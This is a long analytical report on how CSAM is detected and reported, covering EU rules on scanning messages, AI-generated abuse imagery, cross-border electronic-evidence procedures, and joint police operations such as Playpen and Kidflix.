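In tests, PhotoDNA's false-match rate was no more than one in 50 billion. Amazon scanned "billions" of items. If it scanned 10 billion, PhotoDNA would on average have produced less than one false match, but Amazon had more than a million. It must have used a different tool or a much looser setting, even though it described the exercise as a search for known material.

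On the same assumption, Amazon's software was wrong only about once in every 9,000 items, but real CSAM was so rare in the data that false alarms outnumbered true ones by 250 to one. Whether most alarms are true depends on how common the material is as well as how accurate the software is.

Companies that scan messages in the EU report much lower figures. At Google, reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items its software flagged in 2024, or 0.54%. Meta reported 0.12%, but it counted only items it restored after a user appealed. This leaves out people who were wrongly accused and didn't appeal, so the real rate could be higher. Yubo, a social app for young people, looked for new images and grooming, and its moderators took no action on 13% of the cases its software flagged as grooming.

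A company can reduce false alarms by requiring a closer match, but then it misses more real material. It can also have staff check every match before reporting it. Amazon checked its matches after reporting them, so NCMEC had to handle a million reports it should never have received.

### The dispute over private messages

In the EU, scanning private messages requires an exception to the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications and has covered messaging services since December 2020. Legislators created a temporary exception in 2021. It lapsed on 3 April 2026 after the European Parliament rejected an extension, as Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026) reports. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) shows that a replacement was adopted on 23 July.

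The new exception runs until 3 April 2028. It lets companies scan but doesn't require them to, and at Parliament's insistence it excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection*. It therefore doesn't cover WhatsApp and Signal, as Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) notes. Companies that scan must use the least intrusive technology available, let users complain, and delete the data within 12 months.

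Supporters argue that police would otherwise lose most of their leads. Catherine de Bolle, then Europol's director, expressed grave concern as the old exception was about to lapse. The centre-right EPP Group in the European Parliament put the loss at up to 55,000 missed reports a day in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*. That number can't be right for Europe, because it is close to the CyberTipline's worldwide total of about 58,000 a day in 2025. Reports concerning the EU averaged about 2,600 a day in 2024, and many of those came from social media rather than private messages.

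The smaller figure is still a lot of leads. Child-protection groups add that matching against known images reveals nothing about messages that don't match. Several also want companies to look for grooming, because by the time a known image turns up, somebody has already abused the child in it.

Opponents object to searching everyone's messages without suspicion. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports the German Bar Association's view that such searches do not become lawful just because companies do them voluntarily. The association would allow searches only for known material, aimed at particular suspects and approved by a judge. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Patrick Breyer, a former Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, adds that the Commission has never managed to link the scanning to convictions.

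Breyer has a good point about the evidence. The Commission found the available data "insufficient" to settle whether the scanning was proportionate, then said that nothing indicated it was disproportionate. With data this poor, the lack of such signs means very little. But the same gaps make it hard to argue that scanning doesn't work. The lapse from April to July could provide better evidence if companies publish what they stopped detecting and police publish how many investigations they lost.

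Negotiators are still working on the permanent law that the Commission proposed in 2022. At least nine member states want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a community news digest. Parliament wants to limit searches to specific users and known material, and to require approval in advance. The two sides had provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted messages, but Reuter reported on 2 December that the Irish presidency of the Council had proposed dropping the explicit protection for those messages. The German Bar Association fears that companies could then scan messages on a user's phone before it encrypts them. The next talks are due on 8 December 2026. If they fail, the temporary rules stay in force.

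### What changes with AI-generated images

Hash matching misses a new AI-generated picture until an analyst reviews it and adds its hash to the database. Companies can then find later copies as easily as copies of any other image. This works against people who trade the same files, but someone who generates new pictures for his own use may never produce a match.

Companies can look for new images with a classifier, software that estimates what a picture shows. The difficulty is again that the material is rare. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as CSAM. The Commission quotes a false-positive rate of 0.1% for a classifier made by Thorn, an American non-profit. At that rate, a search of Microsoft's items would have produced about 9.6 million false alarms. Human reviewers could not check that many pictures, so a company would have to raise the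 software's threshold for flagging an image and accept that it would miss more CSAM.

The provider of a hosted model has an advantage here because it can also read the prompt and knows which account sent it. The dispute over private messages probably matters less too, since the EU rules concern communication between people, and a user prompting an image generator is not writing to another person. OpenAI sent the CyberTipline 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024, according to TechStory. Its user numbers and detection methods may both have changed in that time, so the increase does not measure how much more its customers offended. It does show that a model provider can detect and report at scale.

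Someone who runs a model at home has no provider to report him, so he enters the reporting system only if he uploads a picture to a company that scans, or if someone who receives one complains. Kale and colleagues found that most AI-generated abusive material comes from open-weight models. The CyberTipline's AI figures therefore probably provide a good deal of information about hosted services and what people share, but very little about what people make and keep.

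AI also makes victims harder to identify, because investigators often can't tell real children from synthetic ones. An officer could spend weeks searching for a child who doesn't exist, time he could have spent on a real victim. Or he could dismiss a real picture as a fake, which would be worse. Companies could help by marking what their models produce. Amazon says it puts an invisible watermark on every image from its image models, but someone running an open-weight model at home has little reason to do the same.

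### A reporting centre for other AI misuse

A customer who asks a hosted model for 500 versions of an email in which a bank tells people to reset their passwords may be a fraudster, or may work for a security firm that the bank has hired to train its staff. The text would be the same in both cases, and whether there is a crime depends on what the customer does next. By contrast, an analyst can usually recognise CSAM from the file, and possessing it is normally a crime in itself.

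A law that created a reporting centre for AI misuse would have to specify when a provider must report a customer. If it required a report for every suspicious request, the centre would receive huge numbers of innocent people's conversations. A narrower duty could apply only when the provider also has evidence of harm, such as a complaint from a victim or a link to a known fraudulent website. That would miss many offenders, but police would have a better chance of using the reports.

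Legislators would also have to decide whether providers must search for misuse. The American model doesn't require searching, so a provider that never looks has little to report. Requiring it would produce more consistent data, but would raise the objections Europeans make to scanning messages, and possibly a constitutional objection in the United States.

A shared list would be useful for things that recur, such as model files built for abuse, payment accounts and website addresses. It would do little against prompts, because a user can reword one in seconds. The centre would need legal permission to hold dangerous material, such as working malware, as NCMEC has for CSAM. It should also require each report to include at least the user's probable country and what the AI did, and have people check automated matches before anyone sends them. NCMEC's experience with Amazon supports both requirements.

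The hardest decision might be which countries to send reports to. Nearly every police force treats the sexual abuse of a real child as a crime, so NCMEC can build links with 170 countries and territories without much worry about what each will do with the names in a report. Fraud reports could probably be shared almost as freely. A report about political disinformation could identify a dissident to the government he is criticising, so a centre that covered disinformation would need to refuse some countries and decide which ones to refuse for each offence.

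A similar reporting system for AI misuse would also need police with time to read its reports. Danish police opened fewer child exploitation cases as they received more reports, and most police forces already assign specialists to that crime.

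## Surveys and response times: the delay in obtaining evidence from abroad

A CyberTipline report can give a detective in Lisbon an account name and an internet address within days. To convict anyone, she will probably need more evidence from a company or police force abroad, which can take months or years to obtain. Europol's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges* estimates that over half of all criminal investigations now include a request for electronic evidence in another country. Few governments keep good statistics on the delays, so most of what is known about them comes from surveys of police, prosecutors and judges.

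### From Lisbon to Washington and back

In the hypothetical case, a man in Japan used an American AI image service to make sexual images of a Portuguese girl. The Portuguese police want his prompts, the photographs he uploaded and the images the service made. American law generally stops a company from giving the content of a customer's communications to a foreign government, so the usual route is mutual legal assistance (MLA).

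The investigator first works out which company holds the data. AI services can make this harder, because the app, the model behind it and the computers that run it may belong to three firms. A prosecutor then writes the letter of request, gets it translated and sends it to Portugal's central authority, which handles these letters for the whole country. Officials there check it and forward it to the US Department of Justice.

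American officials check the letter against American law. To get content, the Portuguese must show probable cause, meaning specific facts that make it likely the account contains evidence of a crime. If they write only that police suspect the man, the Americans will probably send the letter back for more detail. Once the Americans accept it, a federal prosecutor asks a judge for a warrant and serves it on the company. The company searches its records and gives the results to the American authorities. They check that nothing goes beyond the warrant, then send the material to Lisbon through the central authorities.

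The company's search may take only a few days. Queues, translation and corrections take up most of the time, because the letter passes through half a dozen offices that all have other work. The usual estimate of the total comes from *The mutual legal assistance provisions of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2014), a report by the Cybercrime Convention Committee, which represents the countries in that convention. The report found that replies normally took six to 24 months and that authorities often abandoned investigations. Police shared information informally 10 to 50 times as often as they used mutual legal assistance, although in most cases they could not use that information in court.

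That estimate is twelve years old and came from governments' answers to a questionnaire. Most governments couldn't say how many requests they handled. Japan, one of the few that could, received 11 requests for data in 2013 and sent one. The estimate is useful as history, but the Portuguese can't use it to predict how long they would wait today.

Some of the old obstacles remain, however. The UK government (2026) has published a new protocol to the European convention on mutual assistance that lets each state set conditions for accepting requests electronically, so governments are evidently still deciding whether to accept requests by email.

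### Australia and the Philippines

The need for foreign evidence is especially clear when offenders in one country pay for the abuse of children in another. *Mutual legal assistance in investigating online child sexual exploitation and abuse* (2026), published in *Criminology & Criminal Justice*, analyses how Australia and the Philippines use mutual legal assistance in such cases and what Vietnam could learn from them.

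The two countries have a mutual legal assistance treaty, which many pairs of countries do not. A Philippine prosecutor who helped send an Australian offender to prison said that her country has such treaties with nine states, according to MindaNews' *Partnership with international law agencies needed to combat human trafficking* (2025). With other countries, Philippine prosecutors have to rely on a wider convention or on the other country's goodwill.

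A treaty does not make police intelligence admissible as evidence. In 2014 the Cybercrime Convention Committee gave Australia as an example of a country where only material obtained through mutual legal assistance (MLA) could be used as evidence. The Philippines was willing to informally share evidence of crimes by foreign nationals, but Australian prosecutors would still have needed a formal request before a trial. Australia sent 97 requests for data in the year to mid-2012 and received 10, so it depended on other countries' offices far more than the reverse.

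### What police and prosecutors reported

The best recent survey is in Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025*, published in July 2026. SIRIUS is their joint project to help investigators get data from companies. Europol surveyed police in the second half of 2025 and received 227 responses, 197 of them from the EU. Eurojust received 63 responses from judicial authorities, mostly judges and prosecutors, across all 27 member states. The questions were about 2024, so the answers describe the system before the EU's new rules on electronic evidence.

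Police mostly send their requests directly to the company that holds the data. When Europol asked EU officers which type of request they had used most, 57% chose direct requests, which a company may answer voluntarily, while 14% chose mutual legal assistance (MLA) and 12% chose the EU's European Investigation Order. Judicial authorities, who could give more than one answer, preferred the formal routes, with 86% naming the European Investigation Order, 63% MLA and 59% direct requests.

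The two groups probably differ because an officer looking for a lead often needs only an internet address or a phone number, which companies will give out voluntarily, while a prosecutor needs evidence that a court will accept and may need content as well. The law on voluntary disclosure also varies. Fourteen member states let their authorities collect data from foreign companies in this way, four do not, and the other nine have no clear rule.

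Eurojust also asked judicial authorities to name their three main problems with formal requests:

| Problem | Requests to other EU states | Requests to non-EU states |
|---|---|---|
| MLA takes too long | 38% | 73% |
| No timely answer in urgent cases | 25% | 38% |
| Partial replies | 29% | 37% |
| Data retention too short or lacking | 27% | 33% |

Delay is the main complaint about countries outside the EU. But the 73% is the share of respondents who listed it among their main problems, so we can't tell from it how long they waited or whether the wait has become shorter since 2014.

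The survey was voluntary, and 197 officers is only about seven per member state. Officers with strong opinions or regular dealings with SIRIUS may have been more likely to answer. Results from small groups can also change sharply from year to year. Among police outside the EU, satisfaction with how their department dealt with foreign companies fell from 78% to 53% in one year, but only 30 people answered, and Europol and Eurojust say a change in who took part may explain the fall.

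Inside the EU, 72% of officers were satisfied. Most of them rarely use MLA, which would explain the high figure despite the complaints about it.

### How often companies answer

Eight companies publish figures that Europol and Eurojust could compare over several years: Airbnb, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Reddit, Snap, TikTok and Yahoo. EU authorities sent them 303,289 requests in 2024, about three and a half times as many as in 2018. The companies reported that 76% of the requests succeeded, up from 58% in 2018.

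Each company decides what counts as success, so companies may differ on whether a reply with half of what the police wanted is a success. The average also depends heavily on Google and Meta, which together received 82% of the requests and had success rates of 83% and 74%. Reddit's rate was 10%. If all eight companies counted equally, the average would be about 55%.

None of the eight is a dedicated AI company. A young AI firm that has seldom dealt with foreign police may answer less reliably than Google does, at least at first. Officers are starting to need data from such firms, and 8% named AI platforms among the services most relevant to their investigations, up from 2% in 2022 and none in 2023. That is only about 16 people. Each officer could choose up to five kinds of service, and 65% chose social media. The share naming AI platforms will probably grow as AI companies send more reports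 to the CyberTipline, since any report could lead to a request for more data.

Company staff told Europol and Eurojust that some requests fail because officers address the wrong legal entity, leave out the account's unique identifier, or ask for a "full dump" of everything the company has. Training could prevent many of these mistakes, but it would do less about conflicts between two countries' laws, which the companies ranked first among their difficulties.

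### Data that the company has deleted

Suppose the image service deletes prompts after 90 days, and the girl goes to the police after 60. If an MLA request then takes six months to reach the company, it will arrive five months after the prompts were deleted.

Police can sometimes prevent this with a preservation request, which asks the company to keep a copy of the data while the formal request is under way. The Budapest Convention provides for these requests, which need less scrutiny than a demand for the data because the company discloses nothing yet. But in this example the police have only 30 days to find out which company to ask.

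In the SIRIUS survey, 41% of the EU's judicial authorities said they had asked for data from a foreign company and found it already gone. Another 43% had made no such requests, so the problem affected 72% of those who had. About a third of those affected said it significantly changed the outcome of their case, though that is only about nine people.

Eurojust asked whether the data had gone "by the time you submitted the request". Where the answer was yes, the companies had deleted the data before the legal procedure began, so a faster procedure would not have saved it. An earlier complaint, a quicker investigation, or a law requiring companies to keep data for longer would have helped.

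Until 2014, an EU law required telephone and internet companies to retain traffic and location data. The Court of Justice of the European Union then struck it down for interfering too much with privacy, and member states have followed their own rules since. In April 2024 the court ruled that member states may require internet access providers to keep everyone's IP addresses to fight crime, if the providers store them strictly apart from other data so that nobody can use them to reconstruct a person's private life. Investigators may still access traffic and location data that reveal someone's private life only for serious crimes, and a court or an independent body must approve the access first.

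Retention rules vary just as much outside the EU. Kosovo requires providers to keep data for a year and Switzerland for six months, while Canada has no national minimum. The European Commission has been considering a common rule for the EU.

Keeping IP addresses would help police link an internet connection to a name, but it would not preserve the content of what somebody typed into an AI model. For child exploitation, the REPORT Act of 2024 requires American companies to preserve what they report to the CyberTipline for a year, up from 90 days. An AI company that notices a customer preparing a fraud has no equivalent hotline to report to, so the requirement would not cover its records.

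### Orders that go straight to the company

Governments have tried to shorten the process by letting one country's authorities send orders to companies in another.

The United States did this with the CLOUD Act of 2018. The law requires American companies to give American authorities data they control, even if they store it abroad. It also allows agreements that lift the American ban on disclosing content, so that foreign authorities can send orders in serious criminal cases directly to American companies. The UK and Australia have such agreements. If the girl lived in Leeds, British police could ask a British judge for an order covering the man's prompts and send it to the image service without going through the Department of Justice. They could not use the agreement to target an American, but the suspect is in Japan.

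The EU's e-Evidence rules have applied since 18 August 2026. They created the European Production Order, for obtaining data, and the European Preservation Order, for preserving it. Eurojust now helps national authorities use both. A judicial authority in one member state can order a company in another to produce evidence it possesses (Murray, 2026, *New EU laws require Ireland to hand over electronic evidence*).

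*EU e-Evidence* (Judge-Raza, 2026), a law firm's guide for American companies, says that a company normally has ten days to produce the data, and eight hours in an emergency. It must preserve data for 60 days. The authorities can extend this by 30 days, or for longer if they follow up with a request to produce the data. A company that defies an enforceable order can be fined, and each country must set the maximum fine at 2% or more of the company's worldwide turnover.

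These rules cover messaging and other communications services, internet domain services, and many online services that store or process data for their users. Judge-Raza's examples include cloud hosting, gaming and software sold as a service, so a commercial AI image service that stores its customers' files is probably covered. Such a company falls under the rules if it has a significant number of users in a member state or aims its service at one, even if it has no office or server in Europe. It must then appoint a legal representative in the EU. A website isn't covered just because Europeans can open it. The rules also exclude financial services, so police who want a customer's card records from a payment firm may still need the older methods.

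The change is particularly large in Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. Ireland never joined the European Investigation Order, so authorities elsewhere in the EU had to use MLA to get evidence from Ireland. The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) notes that companies store and process vast quantities of data there. Irish authorities also have to enforce orders against companies with representatives in Ireland, and the government is setting up a new office to do this.

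The new rules have been in use for less than four months, which is too short a time to show whether companies meet the deadlines. Judge-Raza reports that the Commission acknowledged some member states were less ready than others, so there may be temporary workarounds. When Europol surveyed police in late 2025, only 8% knew the new rules well and 40% did not know them at all. Companies said they could not predict how many orders they would receive.

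Some companies also said they might stop answering voluntary requests once the binding system was running. Denmark does not take part in the new rules and relies heavily on voluntary answers, and a Danish respondent to the survey feared that companies would give Danish requests a lower priority. The same could happen to police in any country outside the system.

### The protocol that still needs one ratification

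The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention would extend some of this beyond Europe. It would let authorities order subscriber information, such as the name on an account, directly from a company in another member country. For traffic data, such as records of when an account connected and from where, they would still have to go through the other country's government, but by a quicker procedure. The protocol also provides for emergency help and joint investigations. It lacks the EU rules' binding deadlines for companies, and its direct orders don't cover content.

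The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect. As of 19 November 2026, four countries had ratified it and 52 had signed it, according to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*. Hungary ratified in February and Costa Rica in April. The president of Eurojust wrote in the SIRIUS report that he looked forward to the protocol's introduction in August, alongside the EU rules, but no fifth country had ratified by then. The protocol is still much closer to taking effect than the UN convention.

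### The four-country case under the old and new rules

The Portuguese can now send a production order to the image service's representative in, say, Dublin, provided that the service has enough European customers. The order applies wherever the company stores its data, so the Portuguese no longer need a British search warrant to get the files from a server in England.

| What the Portuguese need | Before 18 August 2026 | Now |
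|---|---|---|
| Account details and login addresses | Direct request, which the company may refuse | Binding order, normally ten days |
| Prompts and pictures | MLA to the United States | Binding order, but American law may prevent disclosure |
| Name behind the Japanese internet address | Informal request for a lead, MLA for evidence | No change |
| Search of the man's home | MLA to Japan | No change |

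An EU order can demand the prompts and pictures from an American company, but Judge-Raza warns that the US Stored Communications Act may still prohibit the company from handing over such content. The company can then object under the EU procedure for conflicts with foreign law, and Portugal may have to use MLA after all. A preservation order would at least prevent the files from being deleted in the meantime, since the company can preserve data without disclosing it.

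The eight-hour deadline might not apply either. The EU rules define an emergency as an imminent threat to a person's life, physical integrity or safety, or to critical infrastructure. The man's threat to publish the pictures may not meet that definition by itself, though signs that the girl might harm herself probably would.

The process stays the same in Japan because the login address belongs to a Japanese broadband company with no European customers and no representative in the EU. If the protocol were in force and Japan accepted such orders, it could help investigators obtain the name, but it would not help with the search.

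Even so, the new rules could save a lot of time. If the company had refused a direct request under the old rules, the Portuguese would have needed MLA twice, because they had to see the American records before they knew to ask Japan. If each request took a year, they would have waited two years for evidence they could use. If the new rules cut the American request to ten days, they would wait a little over a year.

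### When no company holds the data

A faster order would not help the Portuguese get the prompts if the man ran an open-weight model on his own computer. They could still send an order to the social network he used to threaten the girl, which would help them find him and give them evidence of the threat. But the evidence of how he made the pictures would be on his computer in Japan.

If he had never contacted anyone, police might get a download record from the site where he found the model, but only if they already suspected him and the site kept such records. Many people download models lawfully, so the record would prove little by itself.

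Some companies hold the data but are hard to reach. An offshore "nudification" site may have many customers in the EU and break the rules by not appointing a representative. Because authorities enforce orders in the country where the representative is, they would have nowhere to enforce one against the site. If the operator also has no money in Europe, a fine would have little effect. Police would again have to ask the country where the operator lives for help, or press the hosts and payment firms the site depends on.

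The same limits apply to other AI misuse. Suppose someone in Brazil uses a large American chatbot to write fraudulent emails to people in Spain. Spanish authorities could probably get his account details from the chatbot's provider within ten days, because it has many European customers. If he uses a downloaded model instead, they could order the email company to identify his account, but they might never learn that he used AI. That may not matter much for a fraud charge, but it would for an offence that depended on the use of AI, because proving that offence could require records that don't exist.

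Like MLA, a European Production Order is available only in criminal cases, so a regulator who wants an AI provider's test results would have to rely on whatever powers it has under the AI Act.

### The privacy objection

Mutual legal assistance (MLA) is slow partly because two governments and a court examine each request. An order sent directly to a company skips some of that examination. *e-Evidence and the GDPR*, a podcast episode from the Dutch counter-terrorism research centre ICCT, raises the concern that companies and authorities must now make quick decisions about data that is often sensitive.

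AI companies hold a great deal of sensitive data because people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages. A year of those conversations could reveal more about someone than a list of phone calls. A company with ten days to respond to a doubtful order, and a possible fine of 2% of its turnover, may decide it's safer to comply than to contest it.

Another danger is that impostors could exploit an eight-hour deadline by convincingly imitating an urgent police request. Several companies told Europol and Eurojust that they struggle to verify that a request comes from the police, and SIRIUS now gives them a list of genuine police email domains.

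The EU rules include safeguards against misuse by real authorities. A judge must approve an order for content, and the crime must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The ordering country usually has to notify the authorities where the company has its representative, and they can refuse if the order would clearly violate fundamental rights. They can also refuse if their own law permits the conduct, unless the offence is on a list of serious crimes that includes the sexual exploitation of children. The new system therefore retains a dual criminality test, and authorities could still refuse an order concerning an AI offence that only one member state recognises.

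Countries joining the protocol can add safeguards. Verdragenbank's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* records that Hungary and Costa Rica both require a prosecutor, a judicial authority or another independent body to issue or supervise any order for subscriber information sent to a company on their territory. Both must also be sent a copy of the order when the company is, and Costa Rica may tell the company to consult Costa Rican prosecutors before answering. These checks restore a little of the delay the protocol was meant to remove, but a company could hardly judge a foreign order properly without them.

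The protection is weaker for names than for content. Under the EU rules, a prosecutor can order subscriber information without going to a judge. The Court of Justice took a similar view in 2024, ruling that matching an IP address to a name purely to identify a suspect is not a serious enough intrusion to need a court's approval first. That seems reasonable when the suspect is blackmailing a child, but it is less reassuring for someone who criticises a minister anonymously, because their name may be all the authorities want.

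## Case reports: joint operations that reached sites and their users

A request for evidence usually concerns one suspect. In a joint operation, police obtain a whole site's records, or trace the payments to it, and send leads about hundreds of users to the countries where those users live. Nearly everything the public knows about these operations comes from the agencies that ran them, directly or through news reports that repeat their announcements.

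### Playpen

Playpen was a forum for sharing CSAM on the dark web, a part of the internet that people can reach only with software such as Tor. Tor hides the internet addresses of both a site and its visitors, so police who find an illegal forum can't find out who runs it by asking an internet company. Steven Chase created Playpen and was its lead administrator, according to the US Department of Justice's *Florida Man Sentenced to Prison for Engaging in a Child Exploitation Enterprise*.

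In December 2014 Chase accidentally exposed the site's real address. Law & Crime reports that a foreign police officer noticed and told the FBI. Agents then copied the site, searched email accounts under warrants and traced payments to Chase.

Investigators still did not know who the users were, so the FBI ran the site from a government server in Virginia for about two weeks in early 2015 instead of closing it. A federal court approved software that sent agents the real internet address of a user's computer when the user logged in, according to Marco News' *Golden Gate Estates man accused of running child porn website* (2017). With that address, American agents could get the customer's name from an internet provider and an ordinary warrant to search the house. Much of the trial evidence then came from files on the suspects' own devices.

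Europol and police forces around the world helped pursue the users outside the United States. Dual criminality was not much of an obstacle, because trading abuse images of real children is a crime almost everywhere. According to Gizmodo, the FBI said even countries that usually avoid police cooperation were extremely helpful.

By May 2017 the FBI counted at least 350 arrests in the United States and 548 abroad, for a total of 898. Global News reports that Europol counted 870 arrests or convictions, including 368 in Europe. The totals may differ because of different dates or definitions. American prosecutors had charged 25 people who produced abuse material and 51 who had abused children themselves. If the groups did not overlap, those 76 people would equal more than a fifth of the American arrests. Police had identified or rescued 55 children in the United States and 296 elsewhere. Chase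 received 30 years in prison, and his two co-defendants received 20 years each.

### The dispute over the Playpen warrant

A single magistrate judge in Virginia approved the search of every computer that logged in to Playpen. Newsweek Pakistan's *Police say operation is ongoing with almost 300 children identified or rescued* puts the number of computers at more than 1,000 worldwide, while Gizmodo reports thousands. Evidence at a 2016 hearing in one American prosecution put the total at more than 8,000 internet addresses in 120 countries.

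Defendants in the United States objected first that the judge had no power to approve searches so far away. At the time, Rule 41, which governs federal warrants, let magistrate judges authorise searches only within their own districts, with a few exceptions. One exception covered tracking devices, which agents may install inside the district and keep following after the devices leave. The government argued that the FBI's software was similar, because users had in effect visited the server in Virginia and carried the software home.

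The federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected that comparison in *United States v. Werdene* (2018) because the software did not track anyone's movements and searched computers that were never in Virginia. The court held that the warrant was void but let prosecutors use the evidence. American courts exclude evidence mainly to deter police misconduct, and these agents had asked a judge for permission and relied on the answer in good faith. The appeals court in Boston reasoned similarly in *United States v. Levin* (2017), where a lower court had thrown the evidence out. The Boston court thought agents should be encouraged to take new legal questions to a judge. The other federal appeals courts that ruled on the warrant also admitted the evidence.

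Several courts thought the warrant itself was defective, but most of the convictions survived because the agents had acted in good faith. Agents no longer need to rely on good faith for such searches, because since December 2016 Rule 41 has let a magistrate judge approve a remote search outside the judge's district if someone has used technology to conceal where the computer is.

The privacy objection was that the warrant was too broad. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued that a warrant covering anyone who logged in was a general warrant. The US constitution forbids general warrants, which do not specify whom or what agents may search. The government answered that the warrant covered only people who logged in to Playpen, and that hardly anyone could do so by accident. Most judges agreed with the government. The government's argument is fairly convincing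 for a site with no lawful purpose, but it would be much weaker for an AI image service with thousands of lawful customers, because logging in there would not suggest a crime.

Privacy International, a British campaign group, raised the sovereignty objection in a brief to the court in *Levin*. Searching a computer abroad normally requires the other state's consent, and a judge in Virginia cannot give that consent for Austria or Chile. When the US Justice Department proposed the change to Rule 41 in 2013, it said the new text did not purport to authorise searches abroad. It also pointed out that agents can't ask a country for consent before they know which country the computer is in. American courts had little reason to settle the question because the defendants before them were challenging searches of computers in the United States.

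The 548 arrests abroad suggest that many governments were content to use the results. But their cooperation came after the searches, so it is weak evidence that they would have agreed in advance.

Critics also attacked the FBI for keeping the site open, since users kept sharing abuse images through a server the government controlled. The government answered that closing it immediately would have left the users unidentified and some children still living with their abusers. Prosecutors dropped *United States v. Michaud* in 2017 rather than give the defence the software's full code.

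### Kidflix

Kidflix was a dark-web streaming site that opened in 2021. The Bavarian State Criminal Police and Bavaria's central office for prosecuting cybercrime began investigating it in 2022 and led Operation Stream, which involved more than 35 countries. On 11 March 2025, German and Dutch authorities seized the server, which held about 72,000 videos. These details come from CDE Almería, a Spanish university's European documentation centre, whose account closely follows Europol's.

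Users could watch for free but had to pay for higher quality, according to the Bavarian government's *Herrmann und Eisenreich* (2025). They paid in cryptocurrency, which the site converted into tokens, or earned tokens by uploading and cataloguing videos. The Hacker News (2025) reports that investigators identified the suspects by analysing payment transactions. Neither the Bavarian announcement nor CDE Almería's account explains how investigators found the server.

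Europol compared the data with its own records and sent evidence to the countries concerned. One of the leads went to Albania. According to the Council of Europe's *Albania, Germany and others*, the Albanian cybercrime unit opened an investigation based on intelligence from Germany and Europol, and prosecutors in Tirana began a criminal case. Police then arrested a 29-year-old man.

According to the Council of Europe, the Albanians needed production orders under the Budapest Convention to get data from service providers, "potentially" after asking the providers to preserve it. Given that "potentially", the account seems to be partly inferred from the law. Either way, the lead from Germany could start the Albanian investigation, but the Albanians still had to collect their own evidence.

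Police searched homes in 31 countries between 10 and 23 March 2025. By early April they had identified 1,393 suspects, arrested 79 of them, seized over 3,000 devices and protected 39 children. German police searched 96 homes, were investigating 103 people and had so far identified two children from the videos. According to DW, a Bavarian official said investigators had also identified a serial abuser in the United States.

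Most of the suspects matched records in Europol's databases, and Europol took this as proof that most people who commit these crimes are repeat offenders already known to the police. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because the 1,393 suspects were the users whom police managed to identify, and people already in police databases are easier to identify. The other users might include far more first-time offenders.

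### Tracing payments

Norwegian police have shown that investigators can sometimes find buyers through payments alone. In 2025 they developed a way to trace payments in Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to conceal who is paying whom, and used it to find people who had bought access to dark-web forums containing CSAM. On 8 July 2026, Kripos, Norway's national criminal investigation service, announced 28 arrests across Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Canada, the Czech Republic, Poland and Germany (South China Morning Post, *Norway police says 28 arrested in international child porn operation*, 2026).

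Europol helped the Norwegians send each country a package of evidence about its own suspects, according to the World Border Security Congress' *28 arrests in international strike against child sexual exploitation*. Eurojust helped coordinate. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Én nordmann blant 28 pågrepne i internasjonal politiaksjon* (2026) says police took steps to protect three children present during the searches. The payment tracing also led to two alleged sellers, as OCCRP's *Seven-Country Operation Nets 28 Child Abuse Suspects* (2026) notes.

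Sources disagree about when the arrests took place. Europol says late May to mid-June, the South China Morning Post says early June, and Teknisk Ukeblad says early July. More seriously, Kripos refers to "many suspects" without saying how many, so outsiders cannot work out what share of them police arrested. The Norwegians have not published their method either. That is sensible while they are still using it, but defence lawyers may ask to examine it, as they did with the Playpen software.

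Germany led the largest operation of 2026 by number of websites, which ran from 9 to 19 March in 23 countries. Riehle (2026) reports in *Operation Alice Exposes Fraudulent CSAM Platform* that police shut down more than 373,000 dark-web sites and seized 105 servers. All the sites belonged to a 35-year-old man in China. More than 90,000 of them advertised CSAM, and others offered criminal hacking services, but he took his customers' money and delivered nothing. The number of sites is therefore a very poor measure of how much material police removed.

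The customer records were more useful. About 10,000 people had paid the man around $400,000 in total, according to TechRadar's *Global Europol crackdown knocks over 373,000 dark web sites offline*. Police identified 440 of them, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Alice Takes Down 370,000+ Dark Web Sites* reports that investigations into more than 100 were continuing.

A customer who received nothing may have committed only an attempted offence. The Budapest Convention requires states to punish attempts to produce or distribute CSAM, but not attempts to procure it, so the same payment can be a crime in one country and lawful in another. This may be one reason most of the 440 were no longer under investigation, or never had been. They may still be worth investigating, because someone who tried to buy abuse material from a fraudster may have bought it elsewhere.

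### Groups on messaging apps

Offenders can also trade material in private groups on ordinary messaging apps, which leaves police no dark-web server to seize. Lrytas' *Italija išardė vaikų išnaudojimo tinklą, infiltravusi į jį policijos pareigūną* (2026) reports that an undercover Italian police officer in one such network won the trust of a group's administrators, became one himself and gained access to its private channels. Four Italians and a Swiss citizen ran the network.

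The investigators found 996 accounts from 98 countries and detained 17 people, according to 24hod.sk's *Talianska polícia rozbila sieť šíriacu materiály s témou sexuálneho zneužívania detí* (2026). They also passed leads abroad. Two days after Rome's prosecutors announced the operation, on 17 September, *Two men arrested by Singapore police after Italy busts international child abuse* (Chia, 2026) reported two more arrests on an Italian tip-off. Singapore's police were holding the men, aged 27 and 33, for possessing or gaining access to abuse material, which is a crime in both countries.

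INTERPOL coordinated a broader effort against such groups between March and September 2026, through four parallel operations in 17 countries, all in Latin America except Spain and Italy. INTERPOL's *95 arrested in operation targeting distribution of child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports 127 search warrants, 95 arrests and the rescue of one child.

Global News and other outlets described Playpen as one site with one founder, but the INTERPOL effort looks more like a set of separate national cases.

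14ymedio's *Detenidas 95 personas en una operación contra el abuso sexual infantil* (2026) describes several cases. Police in Panama arrested the administrator of a group with more than 700 users. In Ecuador, an investigation of one person linked to a group led to more than 4,000 files. Argentine police arrested a man they accuse of sexual extortion, who had been in contact with more than 260 girls in different countries.

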